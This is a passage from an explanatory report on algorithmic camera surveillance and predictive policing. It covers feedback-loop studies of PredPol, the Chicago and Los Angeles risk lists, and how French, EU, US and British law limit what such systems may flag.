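The people who used the French software were much more enthusiastic about it than the results would suggest. Five of SNCF's six video operators wanted the trials to continue, and nearly all the SNCF and RATP staff the committee met wanted the system made permanent. In Cannes, officers found the first trial discouraging but approved of the later ones, after the town raised the alert threshold and improved its cooperation with the supplier. One Paris police officer thought the software was "perhaps the future, not the present". The French Senate noted that users had unanimously praised the technology, but judged the results too limited and patchy to justify either keeping it permanently or abandoning it.

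Some of this enthusiasm is justified. Operators with thousands of cameras mostly use them to check incidents that someone has already reported, but the software detected people on the tracks whom nobody had reported. At the Gare du Nord, it flagged a person on the Eurostar tracks who had been climbing under a locomotive. RATP said that it had halved its response time after an alert. One such rescue could outweigh many false alerts about benches.

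Operators also tolerate false alerts more easily when there are few of them. One SNCF operator said the false alarms didn't bother him because he always understood their cause. SNCF received so few alerts that it needed no extra staff to handle them. In Cannes, where the alerts never stopped, officers disliked the software. Staff satisfaction is therefore better evidence of workload than of accuracy or of how the people on screen would feel.

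The staff who gave these opinions were not a random sample. All eleven SNCF employees in the trial had volunteered. At Willesden Green, where use was voluntary, some supervisors checked the system every shift and a few refused to use it. Staff answered fewer alerts in the later months, and some acknowledged them hours or days late. TfL eventually set the software to mark any alert as acknowledged after an hour without a response.

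Many of the French staff wanted the software to detect more types of event. SNCF's operators suggested violence, vandalism and automatic real-time searches for people. RATP's staff suggested fights and following individuals without biometric data. One RATP employee wanted the software to pick out unlicensed street sellers, one of the groups that British camera operators watched most closely in the 1990s.

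## What do predictive policing audits show?

The public camera trials mostly counted alerts, so they could not show what happens when flags build up in police records and police then use those records to choose where to look next. Police forces have dealt with this problem for more than a decade in predictive policing, software that forecasts where crime will happen or who will be involved. An officer patrols an area the software flagged, finds an offence and records it, and the record goes into the next forecast. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's flags shape the records later used to judge or retrain it.

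One of the first products, and reportedly the most widely used, was PredPol, which professors at the University of California, Los Angeles released in 2011. They adapted an algorithm for predicting earthquake aftershocks. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give its central formula for the crime rate in area $r$ at time $t$:

$$\lambda_r(t) = \mu_r + \sum_{t_i < t} \theta \omega e^{-\omega (t - t_i)}$$

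PredPol's forecast is a background rate $\mu_r$ plus a boost for each past incident at time $t_i$. The boost's size depends on $\theta$, and $\omega$ controls how quickly it fades. The formula contains no information about race, and the company said this "eliminates the possibility for privacy or civil rights violations", according to The Markup (2021). But its only data are recorded incidents. As Ensign and colleagues point out, PredPol predicts where somebody will report or discover a crime, which may differ from where crimes happen.

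### Drug arrests in Oakland

The company had not released its predictions, so the first independent researchers had to simulate them. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) chose drug crime in Oakland, California, because a health survey allowed them to estimate drug use without police data. They combined the survey with a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics and estimated that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city. But two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times more drug arrests than the rest.

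Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have sent extra patrols to Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was similar.

That result shows the software copying a bias in its data. A further simulation tested for a feedback loop by assuming that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the software sent them, and adding those crimes to the records for later days. The gap in predicted crime rates between targeted and other places then grew well beyond what the original records produced.

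Critics could object that a national survey may not represent Oakland well, or that people don't necessarily use drugs where they live. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, written in defence of the study, replies that the feedback loop appears whether or not the drug-use estimates are right. That is true, but the loop does depend on the assumption that extra patrols find 20% more crime, and the simulation can't show how much more Oakland's officers would have found.

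### Two districts with the same crime rate

Ensign and colleagues used an urn of coloured balls as a simple model of predictive policing. Each ball represents a recorded crime, red for district A and black for district B. Every day someone draws a ball at random and the city's one police officer goes to the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, the ball goes back with another of the same colour. If not, only the original ball goes back.

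Suppose that both districts have the same true crime rate, and an officer finds a crime on one visit in ten. District A starts with 30 records and district B with 10, perhaps because an earlier police chief disliked district A. On average, the next 400 visits go like this:

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting records | 30 | 10 |
| Visits | 300 | 100 |
| Crimes found | 30 | 10 |
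| Records afterwards | 60 | 20 |

Residents of area A commit crimes no more often than residents of area B, but the police recorded three times as many crimes by A's residents. These new records match the software's forecast exactly, so a police chief who checked the forecast against them would conclude that the software worked.

In the long run, the share of visits that go to A settles at a random value drawn from a beta distribution, whose shape depends only on the starting records:

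$$\text{share of A} \sim \text{Beta}(30, 10)$$

The share averages 75% and ends up between about 60% and 87% in 95% of cases. It has under a 1% chance of settling within five points of the correct answer, 50%. Starting with 3 records and 1 makes the outcome much less predictable, but the average is still 75%. A larger archive of biased records mostly makes the error more stable.

The runaway effect occurs when the true rates differ. If an officer finds crime on 10% of visits to one district and 11% of visits to the other, Ensign and colleagues prove that the second district eventually gets every visit. This can take a very long time. On average, the ratio of the quieter district's records to the busier district's halves only when the busier district's records have grown by a factor of $2^{11}$, or about 2,000. At rates this close, an old imbalance in the records would matter far more in practice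 than the runaway effect.

Predictive policing software's predictions shift faster when it discards old records, because each new record counts for more. In a simulation based on the Oakland data, Ensign and colleagues gave each record a 1% chance of being deleted each day. When paired with the second busiest district, the busiest should have received 57% of visits, but its share approached 100% over 1,000 simulated days.

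### Who reports the crime

Victims and witnesses also report crimes, whether or not an officer is nearby. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, and both follow the true rates $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$, the share $x$ of visits to A settles where

$$x = \frac{\lambda_A (1 + x)}{\lambda_A (1 + x) + \lambda_B (2 - x)}$$

For the two busiest Oakland districts, this gives about 60% instead of the correct 57%. For two districts with equal crime rates, it gives exactly 50%, so reports from the public would eventually erase the imbalance of 30 records to 10. This assumes people in both districts are equally willing to call the police, which is doubtful where residents distrust the police.

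The feedback loop is therefore most dangerous for offences that enter the records only when an officer sees them, such as drug possession. It is much weaker for car theft, since owners report missing cars. Smoking on a platform, loitering and sleeping on a bench are more like drug possession, because few people report them.

Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction that discards discovered crimes in proportion to how often the police visit. District A gets 75% of the visits, so the software keeps only 25% of the crimes found there, and it keeps 75% of those found in B. This leaves 7.5 of the 30 new records in A and 7.5 of the 10 in B. With this change, the simulated forecasts moved towards the true rates. But the method needs an accurate log of visits, and it cannot correct for officers who overlook in one district what they would record in the other.

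### Lists of people

Other systems score people instead of places. In late 2013, a Chicago police commander visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Black man with no violent criminal record, to warn him against committing further crimes. Lum and Isaac report that he was one of about 400 people on the department's "heat list" of those it expected to be involved in violence.

By July 2018 the Chicago Police Department's risk scoring system covered 399,412 people, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). The system estimated a person's risk of becoming the victim or the offender in a shooting within 18 months. Anyone the police had arrested in the previous four years got a score, even for a non-violent misdemeanour. Gunshot victims whom the police had never arrested got no score, because victims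 had no identification number in the records.

An arrest could raise a person's score even if it never led to a conviction. Version 5 also counted drug arrests, which in Oakland reflected where the police patrolled more than where people used drugs. From March 2015, officers mentioned the scores in arrest reports. People warned because of their score could also face harsher charges if the police arrested them again.

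The department didn't update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, and its staff didn't understand them well. One district commander guessed that 95% of people with a score were gang members or associates, but the department's data listed 16% as confirmed members. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, evaluated version 1, but the police were already using version 5 when it published the results. Nobody evaluated versions 2 to 5, and the department shut the programme down in November 2019.

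Civil rights groups criticised the Los Angeles Police Department's data programmes at a public meeting in July 2018, and an audit followed. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) describes a system that gave people five points for gang membership, five for being on parole or probation, and more for arrests involving violence or guns. Each "quality police contact", which staff explained as a field interview connected to a gun incident, added a point. Each police area was supposed to list the 12 people with the most points as "Chronic Offenders".

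The areas did not apply this definition consistently. Five of the eight areas the auditors visited took informal suggestions from officers, and two ignored the points. Of the 637 people in the database, 112 had zero points when they were added. Among the 255 with detailed scores, 44% had at most one arrest for violent crime in their points record, and about half had no arrests involving guns. One area issued bulletins instructing officers to stop the people listed, or to "develop reasonable suspicion to do so", although the city's lawyers had approved wording stating that a listing alone did not justify detaining anyone.

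The list's ethnic make-up was close to that of people arrested for violent crime.

| | Active list | Violent crime arrests, 2012–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Latino | 53% | 49% |
| Black | 31% | 34% |
| White | 15% | 12% |

The comparison shows that the selection added little disparity to what was already in the arrest records. It cannot show whether those records were fair, because it would have looked just as good if they were badly skewed.

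The auditors found less harm than critics had feared. Almost 30% of the people in the database had no follow-up entries, and when officers tried to check on someone, they usually couldn't find them. The auditors linked only one complaint and one use of force to the database. But for about half the recorded activity, they could not tell whether the programme had prompted it. Police Magazine (2019) reported that in April 2019 the police chief planned to scrap the programme.

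### Where PredPol sent patrols

Reporters at Gizmodo found PredPol's actual predictions on an unsecured server, and The Markup analysed 5.9 million of them from 38 American police forces. Each prediction marked a square 500 feet wide for extra patrols during a particular shift. The reporters counted the predictions in each census block group, an area of roughly 600 to 3,000 people, and compared the most targeted 5% of block groups with the whole jurisdiction.

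Black or Latino residents made up a larger-than-average share of the most targeted areas in 84% of jurisdictions. The figure was 66% for Black residents alone and 55% for Latino residents alone. The 84% is weaker evidence of disparity if it counts places where either group was over-represented, since chance alone would produce many of those. The results for white residents are stronger evidence, because their share was higher than average in the most targeted areas in only 21% of jurisdictions and in the least targeted areas in 74%.

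One area of Jacksonville, Texas, with 1,810 residents, received 12,187 predictions in less than two years, or about 19 a day. PredPol said the local police had set up too many daily shifts. The police's settings had increased the number of forecasts without any change in crime, much as RATP's 30-second repeat setting produced multiple alerts about the same cleaning trolley.

A disparity in targeting does not prove that the forecasts were wrong. PredPol's chief executive defended them by arguing that poor neighbourhoods suffer more crime, so spreading patrols more evenly would protect victims less. This is a serious argument for burglary, which victims report, but a weaker one for offences that the police mainly find themselves.

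The Markup also compared predictions with arrests in the 11 places that supplied records. Arrest rates in the targeted areas were the same on days with a prediction and days without one. The predictions may have been poor, or officers may have ignored them. The second explanation is plausible because auditors in Los Angeles found that, in January 2019, 74% of police visits to PredPol squares lasted less than a minute, and the most visited square, with 458 visits, contained a police building.

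A feedback loop depends on officers acting on the forecasts. If they only drive past the predicted locations, the loop is weak, but the software also does little to prevent crime.

### The Los Angeles trial

The best evidence against the loop comes from a randomised trial run by a team that included PredPol's founders. The trial covered three police areas in Los Angeles and two districts in Kent, England, and compared patrol locations chosen by the algorithm with those chosen by crime analysts. According to the summary by the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General, crime was almost twice as likely to occur in the places the algorithm picked. Patrols there reduced crime by 7.4%, twice the reduction from the analysts' choices.

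In 2018, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler published a second analysis, of the Los Angeles arrests. Officers made more arrests in the places the algorithm chose, but the higher crime rate there appeared to explain the difference. Within each police area, the share of arrested people who were minorities did not differ significantly between the two methods.

The randomised comparison is evidence that replacing analysts with PredPol did not make arrests much more skewed. It is also better evidence than any available for behaviour-detecting cameras, because no operator has run a randomised comparison of incidents with and without the software.

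But the analysts in the trial worked mainly from crime statistics and maps of past crime, so if those records over-represented a neighbourhood, both of the methods being compared would have sent officers there. If the two methods were equally biased, the trial would have found no difference between them. It also looked at arrests, which leaves out people whom officers stopped and let go.

The trial covered vehicle theft, theft from vehicles and other burglary. These are mostly crimes that victims report, for which the urn model predicts a weak feedback loop. Lum and Isaac studied drug crime, for which it predicts a strong one, so the two results don't contradict each other.

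An audit can also find no significant difference when a modest one exists. Suppose each method led to 300 arrests, and 80% of the people arrested under one method were from minorities. The other method's figure would have to differ by about six points to be significant. A smaller difference could still affect many people if a city used the software for years.

### Journeys that look suspicious

Police now apply similar forecasting to car journeys. In England and Wales, an app called "find and profile" uses machine learning on number-plate records to pick out journeys that may involve "county lines" gangs, which move drugs between towns. Wilding and Hymas report in *Police given AI tech to track 'suspicious' car journeys* that three of the nine regional organised crime units have the app. The police describe the project as a small test on a subset of the data, with an ethics panel. Their documents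 suggest that the app could be used for other types of crime and that the project might collect millions of registrations. Neither the police nor the Home Office gave the reporters an error rate.

The US Border Patrol has a comparable programme. Its algorithm flags vehicles based on where they have been, and agents have stopped, searched and sometimes arrested the drivers (Tau and Burke, 2025, *Takeaways from AP report on how Border Patrol monitors US drivers*).

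Grace Knowles, from Virginia, told the ACLU that an officer stopped her on a road trip in 2025 for staying too long in the left lane. She said he later mentioned "suspicious travel patterns" and showed her a map of where cameras had recorded her car. *Police using AI to flag 'suspicious' drivers who haven't broken law* (Greenwood, 2026) presents her account alongside the ACLU's concern about pretextual stops, in which police use a minor traffic offence to cover for the real reason. If the officer's report mentions only the left lane, nobody can later count the stop as a false alarm. Similarly, the French offence report left out the algorithm, so nobody could use it to count a correct flag.

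Even accurate records can make such a tool look useful when it adds nothing. Suppose 3% of drivers on a road carry something illegal, whether or not the software flags them. Police search 1,000 flagged drivers and nobody else. They find something in 30 cars, and their records show that the software had flagged every driver they caught. Police would have to search unflagged drivers to discover that the software was no better than picking cars at random, and searching innocent people to test software would be hard to justify.

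### From patrols to cameras

Camera placement works like the starting records in the urn. A town that puts 30 cameras in one district and 10 in another will get about three times as many loitering flags from the district with 30, even if people in both behave identically. If the town then uses flag counts to set its next camera budget, the gap persists. The Inner City operators created a similar bias by focusing on one row of bus stops. Camera budgets change more slowly than patrol routes, so a bias in placement could take years to show up.

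A guard's response can also make a doubtful flag look correct. Suppose software flags a teenager outside a shop, a guard asks him to leave, and the incident is logged as "loitering, moved on". The entry records what the guard did, but a vendor checking its software against the log would probably count the flag as correct. Chicago made a similar mistake by treating arrests as convictions.

How much of this feedback reaches the software depends on the product. The French detectors stopped learning once installed, so a mistaken log entry could not retrain them, whereas officers' ratings of FreeForm results feed directly back into Flock's software. With a general vision-language model, the feedback may come through the customer, who sees a log full of "loitering" and types a broader request.

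Chicago's problem with audits of outdated software is likely to recur. A vendor can replace the model behind a camera product without changing the cameras, so a city may publish an audit of software it no longer runs. A new version can also give much worse results, as Qwen's did on judging threat from faces.

Camera surveillance is much easier to audit than patrols, because footage the software ignored still exists until the operator deletes it. Crimes in a district that no officer visits leave no trace in police records, so a later audit can't recover them. With cameras, an auditor can watch a random sample of unflagged footage, estimate how much the software missed in each place, and check whether the people it flagged behaved differently from those it ignored. This doesn't help with streets that have no camera.

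A flag on a video clip is easier to contest than a risk score. A person in Chicago with a high score could not disprove a forecast about the next 18 months. A shopper flagged for putting a bottle in a bag can ask someone to check the recording, provided the shop tells them about the flag and keeps the footage.

Whoever re-examines the footage still has to decide what counts as an incident. If they can see which clips the software flagged, they may look harder for trouble in those. Even if they can't, they may share the control room staff's assumptions about which incidents matter.

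## What does the law allow these systems to flag?

An auditor who re-examines footage needs a standard for what the system should have flagged, and a legislature could set one. France has come closest by listing the only events that systems may flag. The European Union regulates categories of software, American courts ask what an officer knew before stopping someone, and British judges have asked how much discretion a police force gave its officers.

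A customer could type "person acting suspiciously near cars" into an open-vocabulary monitor in a few seconds. That description fits a man who tries one door handle after another, and possibly also a man who has forgotten where he parked.

### France: ministers write the list

In the law of 19 May 2023 that allowed the Olympic trial, Parliament required the software to look only for "predetermined events", with the purpose of preventing terrorism and serious threats to people's safety. The government then chose the eight events by decree. Ministers can therefore change the list without a parliamentary vote, although they must first consult the CNIL, the French data protection authority.

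Opposition deputies challenged the law before the Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews French laws before they take effect. In May 2023 it allowed the software trial, partly because the law kept humans in control of the software and excluded biometric identification. It also attached a binding reservation on how the law must be read, requiring prefects, the state's local representatives, to end an authorisation as soon as the conditions that justified it no longer exist. This limits when and where the software runs, but the government still defines the events it flags.

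The trial's legal basis expired on 31 March 2025. Parliament had tried to extend it through a bill on transport security, but the Conseil constitutionnel struck out the extension on 24 April because it had no link, even an indirect one, with the original bill, according to a later submission by La Quadrature du Net (2025). The objection was procedural and did not concern the cameras themselves.

Parliament tried again in the bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics. *Amendement n° CL45* (Guitton, Bordes and colleagues, 2025) proposed ending the trial in December 2026 instead of December 2027, but failed. The bill's final text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'organisation des jeux Olympiques et Paralympiques* (2026), became the law of 20 March 2026.

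For almost a year, no French law authorised live analysis of street cameras. The city of Nice wanted software to detect vehicles parked illegally outside schools during school hours and alert the municipal police. The CNIL concluded in May 2025 that the law did not permit this. The city sued, arguing that the code allowing street cameras also covered analysis of the images, and that its system was not "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, rejected the case in January 2026. It held in *Commune de Nice* (2026) that the code's silence on algorithms does not authorise systematic, automated analysis of public spaces, even if the system is not high-risk.

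A car parked outside a school is one of the most objective things a camera can detect. If a city needs a statute before using software to detect such cars, it certainly needs one before using software to flag people for "acting suspiciously."

### A trial until 2030

The government was already preparing a longer extension in the RIPOST security bill. The bill no longer contained its article on the cameras, and the government restored it on 2 July 2026 through the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° 907* (2026). The Assembly passed the bill on 15 July. A joint committee of the two chambers then settled the wording, and Parliament adopted the final version on 21 July.

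RIPOST is now law. The Conseil constitutionnel upheld most of it on 14 August, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026). It objected to some provisions, including rules on police pseudonyms whose scope it found too imprecise, according to Boursorama's *Tous les policiers et gendarmes sous pseudonyme?* (2026). The camera article remains in the law, and La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) lists it among the adopted measures as Article 50.

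Article 50 keeps the purpose and the requirement that events be predetermined, and extends the trial to 31 December 2030. The larger change is that the software may now run in buildings and public places that are particularly exposed to terrorism or serious violence, either permanently or in exceptional circumstances. The interior minister decides which places qualify. The text published by the Assemblée nationale sets different time limits for each situation.

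| Where the cameras are | How long one authorisation can last |
|---|---|
| Events at particular risk, their surroundings and the transport serving them | One month, renewable |
| Listed places at risk in exceptional circumstances | The expected length of those circumstances, up to three months, renewable |
| Listed places permanently at risk | As long as the permit for the cameras |
| Drones | As long as the permit for the drone |

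La Quadrature du Net warns that three-month authorisations could become almost permanent through repeated renewal. The text is looser than this for places permanently at risk, because French camera permits last five years. A prefect could approve the software once at a listed station and not have to decide again before the trial ends. The prefect must still suspend an authorisation when its conditions no longer hold, but those conditions would rarely lapse where the risk is permanent.

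The deadline for evaluating the trial also moves from 2027 to 2030, although the first evaluation found that few alerts led to any action. Some senators want to go further, and the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi visant à généraliser la vidéoprotection algorithmique* (2026) records a Senate bill of 12 May that would put such cameras into general use.

The typed query fails under Article 50 because car theft is not usually a serious threat to people's safety and "acting suspiciously" is not on the decree's list. To add the phrase, ministers would have to publish it and defend it to the CNIL, and would probably have to write down which acts they meant. A closed list does not guarantee precision, since "abandoned object" entered the decree without a definition, but prefects, vendors and operators can't add to it.

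The list applies only to live analysis. Investigators in a criminal inquiry may run analysis software over stored footage under the CNIL's supervision, according to an Assemblée nationale report on cameras in shops. After a series of car thefts, police might therefore be able to search recordings for people lingering beside cars.

Article 45 of RIPOST lets police and gendarmerie intelligence staff run software on number-plate records, in a three-year trial, to detect vehicle movements that may reveal organised crime, vehicle theft or aggravated theft. A decree sets the search criteria, but the text adopted in July keeps that decree secret, and the public learns only whether the CNIL's opinion was favourable. As with the camera software, a match cannot by itself justify a decision about anyone. But drivers can't know which journeys count as suspicious, so they can't argue against the definition.

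### French shops have no list

No French law allows shops to run software that analyses customers' gestures. The Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi visant à encadrer l'utilisation par les commerçants d'outils d'analyse* (2026), a bill to allow it, passed its first reading there on 16 February 2026. It would have let shops try the software against theft until the end of 2027, with a government decree listing the events it could flag. Shops could not have used biometric data or trained software on their customers' footage, and would have had to record what they did after each flag.

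The bill then stalled. Its sponsor, Paul Midy, tried to add the same rules to RIPOST, but the joint committee removed them. La Quadrature du Net reports that the Conseil d'État and the CNIL had both found products such as Veesion's illegal, and that shops were still installing them on a large scale in September 2026.

A supermarket manager who types the query for the car park therefore has no legal basis for it, but may well go unpunished, because the CNIL would first need to learn of the alert, probably from a customer who had noticed a poster. The failed bill would have legalised more flagging but also created records of it, so it is not clear that customers are better off with a ban that shops ignore.

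### What the EU's AI Act reaches

The AI Act, a 2024 EU regulation, bans some uses of AI and imposes duties on others that it classes as high-risk. It has no category for software that detects behaviour without identifying anyone. Such software comes under the Act only if it also does something the Act covers.

| Provision | What it covers | Does it reach "person acting suspiciously near cars"? |
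|---|---|---|
| Ban on individual crime prediction | Judging a person's risk of offending solely from profiling or personality traits | Probably not, because the software also uses what the person is doing |
| Ban on sensitive biometric categorisation | Using biometric data to infer race, religion, political views or sexual orientation, among other traits | Only if the software sorts people this way |
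| Ban on live biometric identification by police, with exceptions | Matching people in public places against a database | No |
| High-risk: emotion recognition | Inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data | Arguably |
| High-risk: profiling by police | Evaluating aspects of a person while detecting or investigating crime | Probably, if police use it |

The Act's definition of emotion recognition includes inferring a person's intentions, and calling someone's behaviour suspicious is usually a guess about what they intend. The preamble excludes the detection of obvious gestures and movements, unless the system uses them to infer an emotion. A search for "person trying car door handles" should therefore fall outside the category, while a search for "person acting suspiciously" may fall inside it if the model relies on posture or gait. No court appears to have tested this reading.

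If the Act's lawmakers intended that result, it is sensible, because the vaguer request would carry more duties. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their training data for bias, keep logs and allow for human oversight.

The typed query also makes it unclear who counts as the developer. The Act classifies software by its intended purpose, which the vendor states. A vendor can sell a monitor for finding lost property and unattended deliveries, and a police force can then type a request that turns it into a profiling tool. Under Article 25, a customer who changes a product's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the developer's duties. Few police forces could meet those duties, since they didn't build the model and probably don't know what its training data contained.

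The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU's 2026 amendments, part of the Digital Omnibus package, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as policing and emotion recognition, and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that EU safety law already covers. Until then, data protection law and national law set most of the limits, as they did in Nice.

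Other member states can write broader permissions. The police law of Baden-Württemberg, which covers the Mannheim trial, allows automatic analysis of patterns of behaviour that point to a criminal offence. It describes the behaviour in general terms, whereas France lists what systems may flag. A police force could try to argue that trying door handles fits that description, and perhaps that "acting suspiciously" does too.

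### When is a way of walking biometric data?

Vendors often stress that they do not use biometrics, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts biometric data much more than ordinary video. Whether they are right depends on how their software processes footage of people. Under the GDPR, biometric data come from technical processing of physical or behavioural characteristics and make it possible to identify a specific person. The strictest rules apply only when the purpose of processing such data is to identify that person.

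Software that turns people into moving skeletons to detect punches usually falls outside the GDPR's rules on biometric data because it doesn't identify anyone. If the operator stored a man's gait to recognise him next week, the rules would apply, even if the software never saw his face. The AI Act's definition of biometric data leaves out the GDPR's wording about identifying a particular person, so the same skeleton could be biometric data under the AI Act but not under the GDPR. However, under the AI Act's preamble the two definitions should be read together, so this is open to argument.

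The GDPR also protects data that reveal someone's health, ethnicity or religion. The European Data Protection Board, which represents the national regulators, says footage of someone in a wheelchair is not automatically health data, but becomes sensitive when the operator uses it to deduce such information. A detector that gives a wheelchair user a high score for moving unusually is hard to classify under this test, because it reacts to the disability without identifying it.

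Footage that isn't biometric is still personal data if someone could recognise the person in it. The operator needs a legal ground for analysing it and must tell people about the analysis. In most cases, people can also object. Passers-by can't practically object to live analysis, because the software has already analysed them by the time they could complain. For this reason, the CNIL concluded in its 2022 position on "augmented" cameras that such systems generally need a specific law setting aside the right to object, which is the main reason French shops need Parliament's permission. Regulators elsewhere in the EU apply the same regulation but may not all reach that conclusion.

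### Can a machine supply reasonable suspicion?

American law does not list what these systems may flag, and its main protection begins when an officer stops somebody. The Supreme Court held in *Terry v. Ohio* (1968) that an officer may briefly detain a person on reasonable suspicion, which requires specific facts that the officer can put into words. In that case, a detective had watched two men take turns walking past a shop and looking in the window, about a dozen times in all. The Court found that the walks, though innocent individually, together justified further investigation.

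The reason police gave for the stop in *Brown v. Texas* (1979) closely resembles the typed query. Officers in El Paso stopped a man in an alley because, as one of them testified, the situation "looked suspicious and we had never seen that subject in that area before". He was describing the incongruity procedure. The Supreme Court unanimously held the stop unlawful because the officer could not point to any facts that supported his conclusion.

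A flag labelled "acting suspiciously" has the same weakness. If the officer opens the clip and sees a man try four door handles, that behaviour can justify a stop, and the software has only drawn attention to it. If the officer receives only a label and a location, they have little more to justify a stop than the El Paso police had.

The Supreme Court has not decided whether the output of behaviour-detecting software can itself supply the suspicion. It has ruled on other sources that direct an officer to a person, and they suggest different answers:

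- **A database.** In *Kansas v. Glover* (2020), an officer ran a number plate and found that the owner's licence had been revoked. The Court allowed the stop, since the officer could reasonably assume that the owner was driving.
- **An anonymous tip.** In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), a caller reported that a young man in a plaid shirt at a bus stop had a gun. Police found one, but the Court held the search unlawful. The caller had been right about the shirt, which did not show that he knew anything about a crime.
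- **A trained dog.** *Florida v. Harris* (2013) concerned probable cause, a higher standard than reasonable suspicion. The Court accepted that a drug dog's performance in controlled tests could make its alert reliable, and gave less weight to records from the street, where nobody learns what the dog missed.

A flag from a vision-language model seems most like an anonymous tip, because the model can describe a plaid shirt well and still judge poorly whether its wearer is about to steal a car. A vendor could try to make its flags more like a drug-detection dog's alerts by publishing controlled tests of the exact behaviour flagged, but nobody could test for "suspiciously" without first defining it. Courts have refused to put a percentage on reasonable suspicion, but real incidents are so rare that an officer who relied only on flags would still mostly stop harmless people.

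Location can make weak evidence look stronger. In *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000), the Court held by five votes to four that running from the police without provocation in a high-crime area could justify a stop. If police use a system's flags to show that an area has a lot of crime, the feedback loop becomes part of the legal justification for stops there.

These rules bind the state. A private guard answers to state law, which often lets shops detain suspected thieves briefly on reasonable grounds.

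Santa Clara County, California, passed an ordinance on surveillance technology in 2016, and cities including Seattle, Oakland and San Francisco followed. Broadly, these ordinances require the police to get elected officials' approval before they buy or use the technology, to adopt a written policy for it and to report on its use. This gives residents a chance to object to a product, which they rarely got with Flock's updates. But officers type their queries months after the officials approve the product and policy, so unless the policy restricts what officers may type, the vote has little effect on what the system treats as suspicious. The ordinances also don't usually cover shops or residents' associations, which buy much of the same equipment.

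### Two cases from the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission can act against private companies for unfair or deceptive practices, and it has used both powers on security technology.

In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using face recognition unfairly. The software alerted staff in hundreds of shops when a customer appeared to match someone on a list of suspected shoplifters. Staff followed customers, searched them, accused them in front of others or called the police, often after a false match. They stopped and searched one 11-year-old girl. According to the complaint, Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it, and false matches were more likely in mainly Black and Asian areas. The settlement banned the company from using face recognition for security for five years and required it to delete the images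 and the algorithms built from them.

The case concerned identification, but little in the reasoning depends on faces. A shop that acts on a flag such as "person acting suspiciously near cars" without checking how often the flag is wrong, or for whom, exposes customers to the same kind of harm. These errors are harder to prove than false matches, because it is easier to show that a customer is not the person on the list than to show that they were not acting suspiciously.

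The Federal Trade Commission's case against Evolv, which makes AI weapons scanners, was about advertising. The Commission alleged in November 2024 that the company had falsely claimed its scanners would detect weapons and ignore harmless items. At one school, a scanner had missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing. The settlement barred Evolv from making unsupported claims about detection and false alarms, and let some schools cancel their contracts.

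A vendor that advertises an accuracy figure for detecting "suspicious behaviour" risks a similar complaint. Open-vocabulary products let customers type in what to flag, so their vendors promise much less and may be harder to challenge for false advertising, even if the products work worse.

### Britain: who decides, and who checked for bias?

The leading British case also concerned face recognition. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, challenged South Wales Police after its cameras scanned crowds he was in. In August 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour on three points. The force's policies gave individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras. Its data protection assessment was therefore deficient. It had also breached the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their actions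 may discriminate.

The third point is the most useful for behaviour detection. The manufacturer withheld its training data for commercial reasons, so the force could not tell whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court found no proof of bias but did not need any, because the force had never taken reasonable steps to find out and could not pass that duty to a vendor. An amendment tabled in France's Assemblée nationale is based on a similar concern, that poorly audited systems could treat comparable people differently and breach the constitutional principle of equality.

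A council or police force that typed the query would have trouble with both parts of the ruling. The choice of whom to single out would depend on how a model interpreted "suspiciously", whereas the Welsh officers had at least drawn up a list of names. The council or force would also need some evidence about whether the model was biased when used this way. A court might be more lenient because behaviour detection does not identify anyone and so intrudes less on privacy, but the equality duty applies regardless of how intrusive the technology is.

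British stop-and-search rules reach much the same result as *Brown v. Texas*. An officer may search someone near cars for stolen goods or break-in tools, but only with reasonable grounds. The statutory code requires those grounds to have an objective basis in facts, information or behaviour, and excludes generalisations about which groups commit crime. A flag that nobody can explain would add little to an officer's grounds.

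No British statute appears to set out which behaviours software may flag. Changes to data protection law that took effect in February 2026 made it easier for organisations to fully automate significant decisions, with safeguards such as a right to human review. These changes matter little where a guard, rather than the software, decides whether to approach someone. In December 2025, the Home Office opened a consultation on a legal framework for police use of face recognition and similar technologies, including software that infers what people feel or intend to do. The consultation could eventually lead to a British list of behaviours that software may flag.

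The equality duty binds public bodies such as TfL and Network Rail, and private companies when they carry out public functions. It usually doesn't bind the owner of a private car park, who could use the query if they can justify the monitoring under data protection law and don't discriminate against customers. Discrimination would be hard for any one customer to prove.

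## Which safeguards work for typed definitions?

Safeguards for typed definitions can limit what people type or create records that would help someone challenge a flag. There is little evidence that these safeguards reduce wrong flags, and most of it comes from number-plate readers and older camera systems. A customer who wanted to prove that a car park's cameras had singled her out unfairly would need to know what someone had typed, whom else the software had flagged and whom it had ignored. Few operators keep all of that, and hardly any would show it to her.

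### A public register

A register would list every anomaly definition in force, exactly as typed, with its cameras, threshold, start date and the name of the person responsible for it. It would cost little, since the software already stores most of this information. With one, a passenger at Willesden Green could have learned that sitting on a bench for ten minutes triggers an alert, and a journalist could have asked a named person at Network Rail why running counts as antisocial behaviour.

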